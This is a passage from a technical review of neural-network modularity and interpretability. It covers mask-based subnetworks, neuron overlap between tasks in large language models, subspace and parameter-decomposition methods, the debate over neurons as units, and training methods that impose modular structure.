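The more general worry is that training a mask is itself a kind of learning. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), masks over untrained random weights reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) matched the performance of a dense network in this way. A mask that performs a subtask well therefore does not prove that the original network used those weights for it.

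Csordás and colleagues tested whether masked layers had started to compute something new by masking roughly half of a network and leaving the other half intact. If they had, the intact layers should have been unable to use the new output. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was when they masked the early layers of the large feedforward network for double addition, though a smaller version of that network behaved like the others.

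They also checked that the method can detect sharing. When they edited the double-addition network so that its hidden layers received both pairs in the same form, the masks for those layers overlapped almost perfectly. The results were also repeatable. Two masks trained for the same pair of image classes had an average intersection over union of 93%.

Still, a mask shows one set of weights that is enough for a task, and other sets may also be enough. In the double-addition networks, Csordás and colleagues deleted one addition's weights from the hidden layers but left the first and last layers intact. Accuracy on both additions stayed around 90%, apparently because the network had spare circuits that could do the same addition.

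### Tasks that share neurons in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), is the largest test of whether related tasks use the same neurons. Neuroscientists have identified separate human brain networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks across these four domains and asked whether six language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, divide these tasks among their neurons in a similar way.

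Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For every neuron in the models' MLP layers, the researchers computed

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient says how strongly a small change in the neuron would shift the model's preference between the two answers. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron that tells singular from plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero. The formula thus combines an upstream and a downstream criterion, and it estimates the effect of swapping each neuron's activation without running a separate experiment for each one.

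For each task, Han and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The average intersection over union between these sets was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the sets are equal in size, two tasks in the same domain share on average a little under a quarter of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains share about 6%. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

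They then ablated the top neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in that domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the fall was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. This is strong evidence of selectivity, much stronger than any from the weight clusters, although the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

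However, the drops do not measure how much a model depends on these neurons, because the ablation replaced each activation with its value on the alternative problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead replaced activations with their averages in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the effects remained selective but most of each ability survived. The within-domain drop shrank from 19.6 to 6.2 points for language, from 32.9 to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning.

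Ablating more neurons does more damage, but less selectively. With the top 5% of neurons in the same model, the original kind of ablation lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains. Neuron overlap is 5.4 times as high within domains as across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5%. Each domain seems to have a core of distinct neurons and many others that it shares with other domains, so deleting enough neurons to remove one ability would probably damage others.

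Han and colleagues also checked whether the tasks' wording could explain the pattern. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity recovered the domains much less well, with an agreement of 0.39 for the best method, and domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an early and much smaller model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. There, the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests the division depends on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 differs from the other models in many other ways.

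The comparison with the brain is less well supported than the grouping. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, and the researchers assigned them to brain networks based on what is generally known about those networks.

### How the choice of unit affects the result

In an earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found a much weaker division. They compared tasks about the form of language, such as making verbs agree, with tasks about its use, such as recalling a capital city. They looked for a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models. A circuit here is a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the network receives misleading activations.

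The median intersection over union was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. The within-group figure is close to Han and colleagues' 12.9%, but the cross-group figure is far above their 3.0%. The choice of unit may explain the difference, since Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single component, and two tasks can use the same layer but different neurons within it. Even so, the circuits for form tasks worked better on other form tasks than on use tasks, so there was some division in function.

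Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, also worked with large components, in Llama models. Their groups of skills did not match standard cognitive categories. Fine-tuning only the components associated with a skill did not give clearly better accuracy than fine-tuning the same number of random components.

Counting the parts that two tasks share, whatever their size, doesn't show whether the tasks use them in the same way. The tasks may, for instance, use separate subspaces of the same part, of the kind that Saha and colleagues look for. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) showed that the roles of attention heads, the components that move information between words, can also change with the task. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B a list of three facts and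 asked whether the first was true. They then left the prompt unchanged but edited the activations in an early layer so that the models answered about the second fact instead. In each model, two heads they tracked switched to responding mainly to the second fact, though counting overlap would include the same heads both times.

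## Modules that do not line up with neurons

Two tasks can share every neuron in a layer and still use separate parts of it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers need two numbers from it, a for task A and b for task B. The neurons carry

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2

Both neurons vary as much with a as with b, so each looks mixed when examined alone. But adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives a, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives b. The axes for a and b are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so a rotation separates the tasks exactly.

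The choice of axes matters for ablation. If a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons carry 2.83 and 1.41. Setting neuron 1 to zero changes the reading of a from 3 to 1 and the reading of b from 1 to −1, which damages both tasks. Setting the value along the a axis to zero leaves 0.71 and −0.71 in the neurons, and the reading of b stays at 1.

Sometimes a rotation isn't enough. If neuron 1 carries a + b and neuron 2 carries b, subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives a, and neuron 2 alone gives b. The axes for these two readings are not at right angles, so no rotation can produce both, but a general linear map can because it can also stretch and skew the space.

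### Three nested tests

Saha and colleagues based a series of tests on these distinctions. Each test multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix Q and divides the result into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and a residual block for everything else. The tests differ in the kind of matrix they allow.

The strictest test allows only permutations, which reorder the neurons without mixing them, so a network passes only if the two functions use different neurons. The next test allows rotations, and the loosest allows any invertible linear map whose condition number (its largest stretch divided by its smallest) stays under a limit. Each kind of map includes the stricter kinds, so the strictest test that a network passes shows how its functions are laid out.

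For recurrent networks, which process their input over many time steps, the researchers trained Q together with two linear readouts. One readout had to produce task A's answers from block A, and the other had to produce task B's answers from block B. The loss did not penalise information about task A in block B, but the researchers kept the training checkpoint that scored best on a rough version of their final measure.

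That measure is the double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ and S₂ are the falls in accuracy on the task each ablation targets, and C₁ and C₂ are the falls on the other task. In the invented example of colour and shape modules, S₁ and S₂ were 40 and 35 points and C₁ and C₂ were 3 and 2, so the index would be 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. The index is strict because it subtracts the larger side effect from the smaller intended effect.

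### Recurrent networks with mixed neurons

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks from neuroscience. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. Both kinds got more than 95% of answers right on every task. They mainly compared the task of pointing away from a stimulus with the task of reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

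| What the test allowed | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons by which task they vary with | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, and ablating them was already selective. Only 30% did so in the tanh networks, and even a trained search for a better assignment of neurons reached a DDI of just 0.08. The rotation and the linear map both revealed a double dissociation in the tanh networks, although earlier researchers had concluded that such networks lacked modules. One plausible reason the two kinds of network differ is that a softplus neuron can stay close to zero throughout a task, whereas tanh is nearly linear around zero, so a tanh network gains less from giving each task its own neurons.

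In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy signals about motion and colour, along with a cue for which one to judge. Sorting neurons and rotating the space both gave an index near zero for every block size, but the full linear map reached 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each function.

| Ablated | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
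| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so ablating the motion subspace removed almost all of the network's ability to judge motion. An index of 0.28 is better than it looks, because the maximum is about 0.37, for a fall from 87% to 50%. The residual also mattered to both tasks, so the networks did not divide cleanly into a motion part and a colour part.

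### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues tested pretrained vision and language models by measuring retrieval instead of ablating. Their vision test set had 100 photographs, each redrawn in 100 painting styles. They trained Q to place pictures of the same scene close together in a content block and pictures in the same style close together in a style block. They then found each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block.

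In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the style block returned 1.1 times as many same-style neighbours as the content block after a permutation, 7.2 times as many after a rotation and 16.1 times as many after a linear map. The content block returned 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3 times as many same-content neighbours as the style block. Most other architectures showed a similar pattern. The main exception was the ResNet family, where even the linear map hardly separated style from content.

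The largest ratios also make the separation look more complete than it was. Even after the linear map, the single nearest neighbour in Swin-Base's style block had the same content about 69% as often as the nearest neighbour in the content block.

The split between grammar and meaning was cleaner. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, reordering the neurons did not separate the two. After the linear map, the meaning block ranked a sentence with the same grammar first only about 5% as often as the grammar block did, and the grammar block ranked a paraphrase first about 21% as often as the meaning block did. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often share words with the original, which makes meaning easier to match. Shared words do not explain the grammar result, because sentences with the same grammar had few words in common.

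Retrieval shows where information is, but not whether the model uses it in that form. In the motion experiment, linear regression found a direction that explained 77% of the variation in the motion signal, yet ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues say the missing experiment is to remove the content subspace and see whether object recognition suffers while texture judgements do not. They found that the style subspace better predicted activity in early human visual areas, and the content subspace better predicted activity in higher areas. The maps were trained without brain recordings, so this result gives some independent support, but it also concerns what information the subspaces contain rather than whether the model uses it.

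### Whether the map creates the separation

The researchers name the two functions in advance and then train a map to separate them. A flexible enough map might find a split in almost any network, so the strength of the evidence for modules depends on the controls.

For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues drew 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the trained map but different orientations. The trained maps had an average DDI of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled motion and colour answers. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels reduced the retrieval ratios to about 1. These results rule out the simplest objection, that any flexible map, or any map trained on arbitrary labels, would give similar results.

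The more informative control used overlapping tasks. When the second task was the same comparison of two stimuli with a delay added, or with a cue about which stimuli to attend to, the index never exceeded 0.052. Saha and colleagues report the best result over all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried, both here and for their headline figures of 0.70 and 0.47. This probably inflates both sets of figures a little, but it cannot explain a gap this large. The method also failed to separate the exact content of an image from its category, as it should, because the content determines the category.

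An untrained network would be a useful further control. Lange and colleagues found that upstream and downstream groupings already differed before training, and Saha and colleagues do not report running their retrieval tests on an untrained network. Their shuffled-label control shows that the map needs a real signal, but an untrained network also passes on signals from its input, and a linear map might be able to sort those too. The missing control matters most for the vision and language results. The recurrent results are safer because they rest on ablations, which damaged one trained ability and mostly spared the other.

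A subspace module must also keep the same role, and none of these controls address whether it does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. A direction can therefore have different roles at different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors, so the results don't establish how often a model uses one direction in several ways during normal operation.

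### Splitting the weights into components

Editing a network also requires knowing which weights perform a given computation. Parameter decomposition is a way to find parts among the weights without using neurons, attention heads or layers as boundaries. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components.

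In the rotation example, if a and b are the layer's inputs, neuron 1 has incoming weights (1, 1)/√2 and neuron 2 has (1, −1)/√2. One component can hold the weights from a, which are (1, 0)/√2 for both neurons. The other holds the weights from b, which are (0, 1)/√2 for neuron 1 and (0, −1)/√2 for neuron 2. The components add up to the original weights, and each affects both neurons. When b is zero, deleting the second component does not change either neuron's output.

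In a real network, nobody knows the components in advance, so APD trains them with three losses:

- **Faithfulness** is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** concerns how many components each input needs. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, adds up only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the original network's output.
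- **Simplicity** penalises components for using more layers than they need, or matrices of higher rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to.

Braun and colleagues argue that a list of neurons, though a perfect description of a network, would be needlessly long and made of parts that each serve several functions. In their example, a network uses neurons scattered over several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. A good decomposition would put that fact in one component, and deleting the component would not change the network's output on any input for which the fact isn't needed.

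In tests on three small networks whose correct decomposition was known, APD found the right components with small errors. The first network was Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, where APD recovered a separate component for each feature. The second computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over more than one layer.

APD takes a lot of compute and requires the number of active components to be set in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the same three aims but changes the procedure. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the new method uses rank-one matrices and learns a function that estimates how important each one is for a given input. It then tests those estimates by deleting random amounts of the matrices judged unimportant.

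Deleting components at random can miss a bad decomposition. Suppose two components add +5 and −5 to the same output. Deleting both changes nothing, so they look unimportant, but deleting either alone makes the output wrong. With thousands of components, a random selection may rarely include the most harmful combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the most damaging combination and train the components to withstand it, a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

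This also addresses the worry that a trained mask can create a function the network never had. Training a mask only requires finding one set of weights that works. VPD's components have to add up to the network's weights, and the important ones have to keep working no matter which of the others are deleted. These requirements make an accidental solution much harder to find, though they don't prove that the components are the network's real mechanisms.

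Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces VPD produced had recognisable functions. For example, two pieces in one attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a boundary around one head would cut through them. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the units of transcoders, which are simpler networks trained to imitate a model's layers, and they were less likely to split one feature into several narrow ones. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand, which they present as a proof of concept.

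The model is much larger than the toy networks but still tiny by current standards. The pieces are much smaller than a module for a language or a topic. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster them into larger components but rarely used it, because the pieces were usually interpretable on their own. The decomposition method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, so its success can't be the main evidence that networks are modular.

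### The case for neurons

Cammarata argues that most neurons already have one function. If so, methods for finding modules that don't line up with neurons may be unnecessary in the layers containing those neurons. He re-examined InceptionV1, the image model that made mixed neurons famous. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

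Cammarata also withdraws one of his examples. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up new jobs related to its original one during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Whether this counts as one job depends on what the boundary is for. The meanings are sensibly related, but a boundary between spelling and meaning would split them. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and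 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He accepts that these percentages depend on what counts as one job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap make a different argument, based on what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases, it pushes the model to say "John". The neuron therefore looks much simpler when judged by its effect on the output than by its inputs, which are plainly mixed. Lange and colleagues found the same gap between upstream and downstream similarity in digit classifiers.

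Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. So even if each neuron has a clear function, a module that holds one fact may have to include many of them.

Neuron-based methods work fairly well in practice. Tigges and colleagues wrote descriptions of neurons that let another model distinguish passages where a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also say that some neurons have several unrelated functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour,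 they worked about as well as trained methods.

Some researchers doubt that neurons are the right units. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. They add that even with perfect features, the residual stream would have too few dimensions to keep them all apart, so two features in different layers can have a strong connection that is useless or harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a different objection, that how interpretable neurons look depends on the text researchers test them on.

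### Where a boundary around neurons would work

Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "neuron". Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap study the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Saha and colleagues tested language models using the output of the penultimate layer, averaged over the words in a sentence. That output belongs to the residual stream, where no such function links a role to a single coordinate. Both sets of findings can therefore be right, and Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD paper, expects roughly this pattern. She points out that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This fits her view but does not show that each piece lines up with a neuron.

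If the case for MLP neurons holds, few functions will be split between a group of these neurons and the rest of the network, so deleting the group is a reasonable way to remove an ability. Han and colleagues' ablations are consistent with this, since they were selective when they removed only the top 0.1% of MLP neurons. Researchers would still have to work out which neurons belong together. In the residual stream, or in a tanh network like Saha and colleagues', deleting a group of units would damage other functions that share them, so an editor would have to remove a subspace instead. In parameter decomposition, the modules would be pieces of weight matrices, so an editor could remove one piece and leave the neurons it passes through in place.

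Fixing a boundary before training is different, because the network can learn to fit it. In the rotation example, the network could just as well have learned to put a in neuron 1 and b in neuron 2. Reserving a neuron for each task would then not hurt performance, as long as the next layer can use either arrangement. It does hurt performance when the tasks need more directions than the layer has, or when they share part of the computation, as the overlapping tasks did in the recurrent networks.

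## Restricting the connections between modules

The simplest way to impose modules is to divide the neurons into groups before training, then remove or penalise the connections between groups. Designers don't assign a role to any group, so a group takes on a distinct role only if dividing the work is an easy way to lower the loss.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman tested this idea under favourable conditions. Their network receives images of two handwritten digits and must output one of the digits. Which one depends on whether each digit is odd or even. For example, the rule might be to output the left digit if both are odd or both are even, and the right digit otherwise. With a 4 on the left and a 7 on the right, the answer is 7. A module that has recognised the 7 can give that answer once it receives a single bit indicating that the other digit is even.

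Each module is a recurrent layer of 25 neurons. It updates its activations over two to five time steps, so the two modules can exchange signals before the network produces its output. Béna and Goodman keep only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules, and this fraction determines Q, the score for modular wiring.

| Fraction kept (p) | Connections each way | Q |
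|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 69 | 0.40 |
| 0.016 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

At p = 0.11, Q is (1 − 0.11) / (2 × 1.11), or 0.40. Network scientists would normally call that very modular, but the modules still have 69 connections in each direction to carry one bit. Q hardly changes as that number falls from 69 to one, which partly explains why specialisation was still weak at Q = 0.4. The trend was easier to see when Béna and Goodman plotted specialisation against p on a logarithmic scale.

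They froze the trained network and measured specialisation in three ways. For probing, they trained a small new network to name a digit from one module's activations. For ablation, they trained a readout to name the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and recorded how much accuracy fell on each digit. For the correlation measure, they compared a module's activations on pairs of inputs that shared one digit. If a module has specialised, its activations should be much more alike when the inputs share its own digit than when they share the other module's.

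Each test gives a score for every combination of module and digit, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1. Suppose a probe of module A correctly identifies A's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 73%. Guessing gives 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.7, and A's specialisation is the difference, 0.2. If module B has the same scores with the digits swapped, the whole network also scores 0.2. This is low because each module holds a lot of information about the other's digit as well as its own.

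All three measures followed the same curve, but they are less independent than they sound. Even the ablation test uses a newly trained readout, so it locates information about the digits that the network may not need for its own answer. Accuracy on the task also rose as Béna and Goodman added connections between the modules, so the networks whose modules had the most distinct roles were the least accurate.

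### Conditions that produce specialisation

Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the size of the modules and the wiring to find out when roles do separate.

For modules to specialise, the two parts of the task have to be separable in the data. When the two digits were often the same, recognising one gave the network a lot of information about the other, and specialisation disappeared. Real data often has such correlations. For example, a horse is more likely than a car to appear on a green background. Specialisation was stronger when the two modules received letters from two different sets, probably because learning to read one set helps less with the other.

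Limited resources also encourage specialisation, but which resource has to be limited depends on the inputs. If each module sees only its own digit, it can learn about the other digit only through the cross-connections, so the number of those connections matters most. If both modules see both digits, neither needs the other to identify the second digit, so limiting the connections has much less effect and the number of neurons matters most. These modules specialise when each is too small to recognise both digits, but even then they specialise less than modules with separate inputs.

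A narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the output also increased specialisation, perhaps because it left the output layer less able to do the computation itself. Giving each module its own output reduced specialisation. In that design, the network takes its answer from the module with the most confident output. Often nearly all the answers came from one module, which therefore needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman concede that deciding the answer and supplying context are separate jobs, a division their measures do not detect.

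A module's role can also change while the network processes a single input. With unchanging pictures and many cross-connections, specialisation collapsed as soon as the modules first communicated, then stayed level. With noisy pictures, where each step brings new information, it kept falling. In a third version, each digit emerged from noise at a random step. If only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialise in it, and the second module switched towards its own digit when that appeared. The role a researcher assigns to the second module would therefore depend on the step at which they ablate it.

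The networks are tiny, and the task is artificial. Specialisation was measured only for the two modules the designers defined, so a specialised group that included neurons from both would be missed. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that moderately sparse connections between modules will reliably give them distinct roles. Large models have plenty of neurons, and all their parts usually receive the same input. Both conditions discouraged specialisation in these experiments.

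### Penalising a network that is hard to cut

Designers can also keep every connection and add a term to the loss that penalises connections between modules. Filan and colleagues derived such a term from their clustering method. The eigenvalues of a graph's normalised Laplacian indicate how easily the graph can be separated into pieces. If the graph consists of k disconnected pieces, the k smallest eigenvalues are zero, and if the pieces are weakly connected, those eigenvalues are small. The smallest is always zero, so they penalised the second, third and fourth. Gradient descent can reduce these eigenvalues because they change smoothly with the weights.

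They tried the penalty on small MLPs that classified digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and measured the result with the normalised cut. A lower value means less of the connection weight crosses between clusters. Each row shows the average over ten networks.

| Training | Normalised cut | Same weights, shuffled | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
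| Pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Penalty and pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty made the networks easier to cut, but shuffling their weights made them easier still, so the penalty had changed the sizes of the weights more than it had arranged them into clusters. With pruning, the penalty did arrange the weights into clusters, since the trained networks scored 13% below their shuffled copies. However, accuracy was nearly four percentage points lower than with pruning alone, on a very easy task, and 46% of an average cluster's connection weight still led to other clusters.

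Filan and colleagues also tried setting up the clusters at the start and then training as usual. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplied the initial weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplied those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About nine in ten connections join neurons with different tags, and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1, so the average size of the weights stays the same.

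This needs no extra computation during training, and in MLPs it left the final networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy. A milder version, used in convolutional networks, had much less effect. The MLP result suggests that gradient descent doesn't necessarily erase a boundary that the training objective doesn't favor. However, these experiments measured only the connections, so they don't establish whether the clusters had different functions.

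### The clusterability loss

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, introduced a penalty that is much cheaper to compute. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the work to more kinds of model. Their measure of clusterability for one layer is

C = (sum of squared weights inside modules) / (sum of all squared weights)

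A weight is inside a module if it connects two neurons in that module. If a layer has two inside weights of 3 and two cross weights of 1, C is 18/20, or 0.9. Without squaring, it would be 6/8, or 0.75. Squaring therefore makes the loss penalize large cross-connections most and many small ones only lightly. For k modules of equal size with randomly placed weights, C is about 1/k.

Golechha and colleagues first used spectral clustering to look for modules in ordinary networks. With two clusters in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, C was about 0.6, where chance gives 0.5. They then trained for modularity in four steps:

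1. Train the network on the ordinary loss for a while.
2. Divide the neurons on both sides of each chosen weight matrix into clusters.
3. Add up C over those matrices, multiply the sum by a constant λ, and subtract it from the ordinary loss, so that a higher C gives a lower total.
4. Finish training on the combined loss.

In practice they usually skipped the first step and simplified the second. Clusters based on the similarity of weights' gradients started with a slightly higher C, but the advantage disappeared during training. So they divided each layer into equal blocks of adjacent neurons, regardless of what the neurons did. The clusters that ordinary training produces were evidently too weak to be worth preserving, and the networks adapted to arbitrary ones.

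The networks adapted almost completely. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 while C reached roughly 1 in every component. In the small language model Pythia-70m, two passes of fine-tuning with the loss concentrated nearly all the squared weight inside the modules.

| Clusters | Chance | C before fine-tuning | C after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
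| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

In GPT-2 small, Golechha and colleagues raised C in one matrix at a time until the model's performance began to drop. The MLP layers' input matrices could usually become more modular than their output matrices.

### Separate wiring without separate jobs

The 2024 paper reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The February 2025 version of the later paper also concluded that the modules specialised. It divided a classifier into four modules and tested each one twice, once with only that module switched on and once with only that module off. One module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for recognising trucks.

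Those figures came from the modular network alone. They would be evidence that the loss increased specialisation only if arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network specialised less. The network also correctly classified more than 95% of the images in every class. A network this small would be very unlikely to do that on new images, so the tests probably used its training images.

By July 2025 the team had changed both the paper's title and its conclusion. In the revised version, the modules were no more specialised than those of ordinary networks, although the circuits were smaller. This version also covers a Gemma model with about a billion parameters, tested on chemistry questions. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) compared the loss with competitive routing and likewise found that the loss gave modules no meaningful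 roles. The loss also lowered accuracy.

The GPT-2 results show how a modular network can fail to specialise. Golechha and colleagues divided the MLP layers into four modules and left only one switched on at a time, using only text that the intact model predicted correctly. About 30% of the ordinary model's predictions fell in the worst category, compared with about 1% of the modular model's. The main text describes this category as predictions that need all four modules, but an appendix describes it as predictions that no single module can make alone.

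The difference affects how to interpret the rest of the results. According to the main text, many of the modular model's predictions needed only one module, which sounds like specialisation. According to the appendix, three of the four modules could each make those predictions alone. That would be redundancy, which is nearly the opposite of what someone editing the model wants, because deleting one module would leave the ability in the other two.

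Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size by removing connections from the image classifiers one at a time and keeping only those needed to recognise a given class. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's, and the modular network's circuit was smaller for every class. On MNIST, the ordinary network's circuits had between 8% and 68% more. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but the reduction is partly a direct effect of the penalty. With four equal modules, three quarters of the connections in a layer run between modules, and the penalty drives most of those towards zero. Comparing the modular network with one that has equally few large weights, but not arranged in modules, would show how much the modules contribute.

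The paper also calculates how much such a boundary limits superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If a block of 16 neurons has room for 100 of them, an undivided layer of 64 has room for about 100⁴, or 100 million, while four separate blocks of 16 have room for only 400. Golechha and colleagues present this as an advantage because researchers have far fewer possible features to search through, but it also reduces the layer's capacity. Digits and modular addition need few features, which may be why the penalty seemed to have little effect on performance in those tests.

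### Penalising long connections

Another approach fixes where the neurons are and lets training determine which ones form a group. In a brain, a long connection takes up space and energy, whereas ordinary artificial neurons have no location at all. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position and added the following cost to the loss, a method they call brain-inspired modular training:

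cost = λ Σ d |w|

Here d is the length of a connection and w is its weight. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 1 adds the same penalty as a weight of 0.1 over a distance of 5. If all the distances were equal, the penalty would be ordinary L1 regularisation, which makes a network sparse regardless of where its connections run.

Gradient descent can change weights but can't move neurons, so two neurons that work together might remain far apart in a layer. The method therefore occasionally tries swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, and keeps the swap if it shortens the wiring. Swapping doesn't change the network's outputs. *Growing Brains* (2023) explains that without this step, a network that already performs well with long connections would keep them. The paper applied the method to recurrent networks and reports that spatial and functional modules emerged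 together.

The results look very clean on simple formulas. One network had to compute two outputs, each from a different pair of its four inputs. It split into two parts with no connections between them. Another had to produce x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². In one layer only three neurons remained active, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. Csordás and colleagues had found that ordinary networks rarely reuse weights in this way. A penalty on connections probably helps, because a second copy of the same computation would need more connections and so increase the penalty.

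Performance fell only slightly on these problems. Accuracy on MNIST dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%. On the formulas, the error rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11 but remained tiny.

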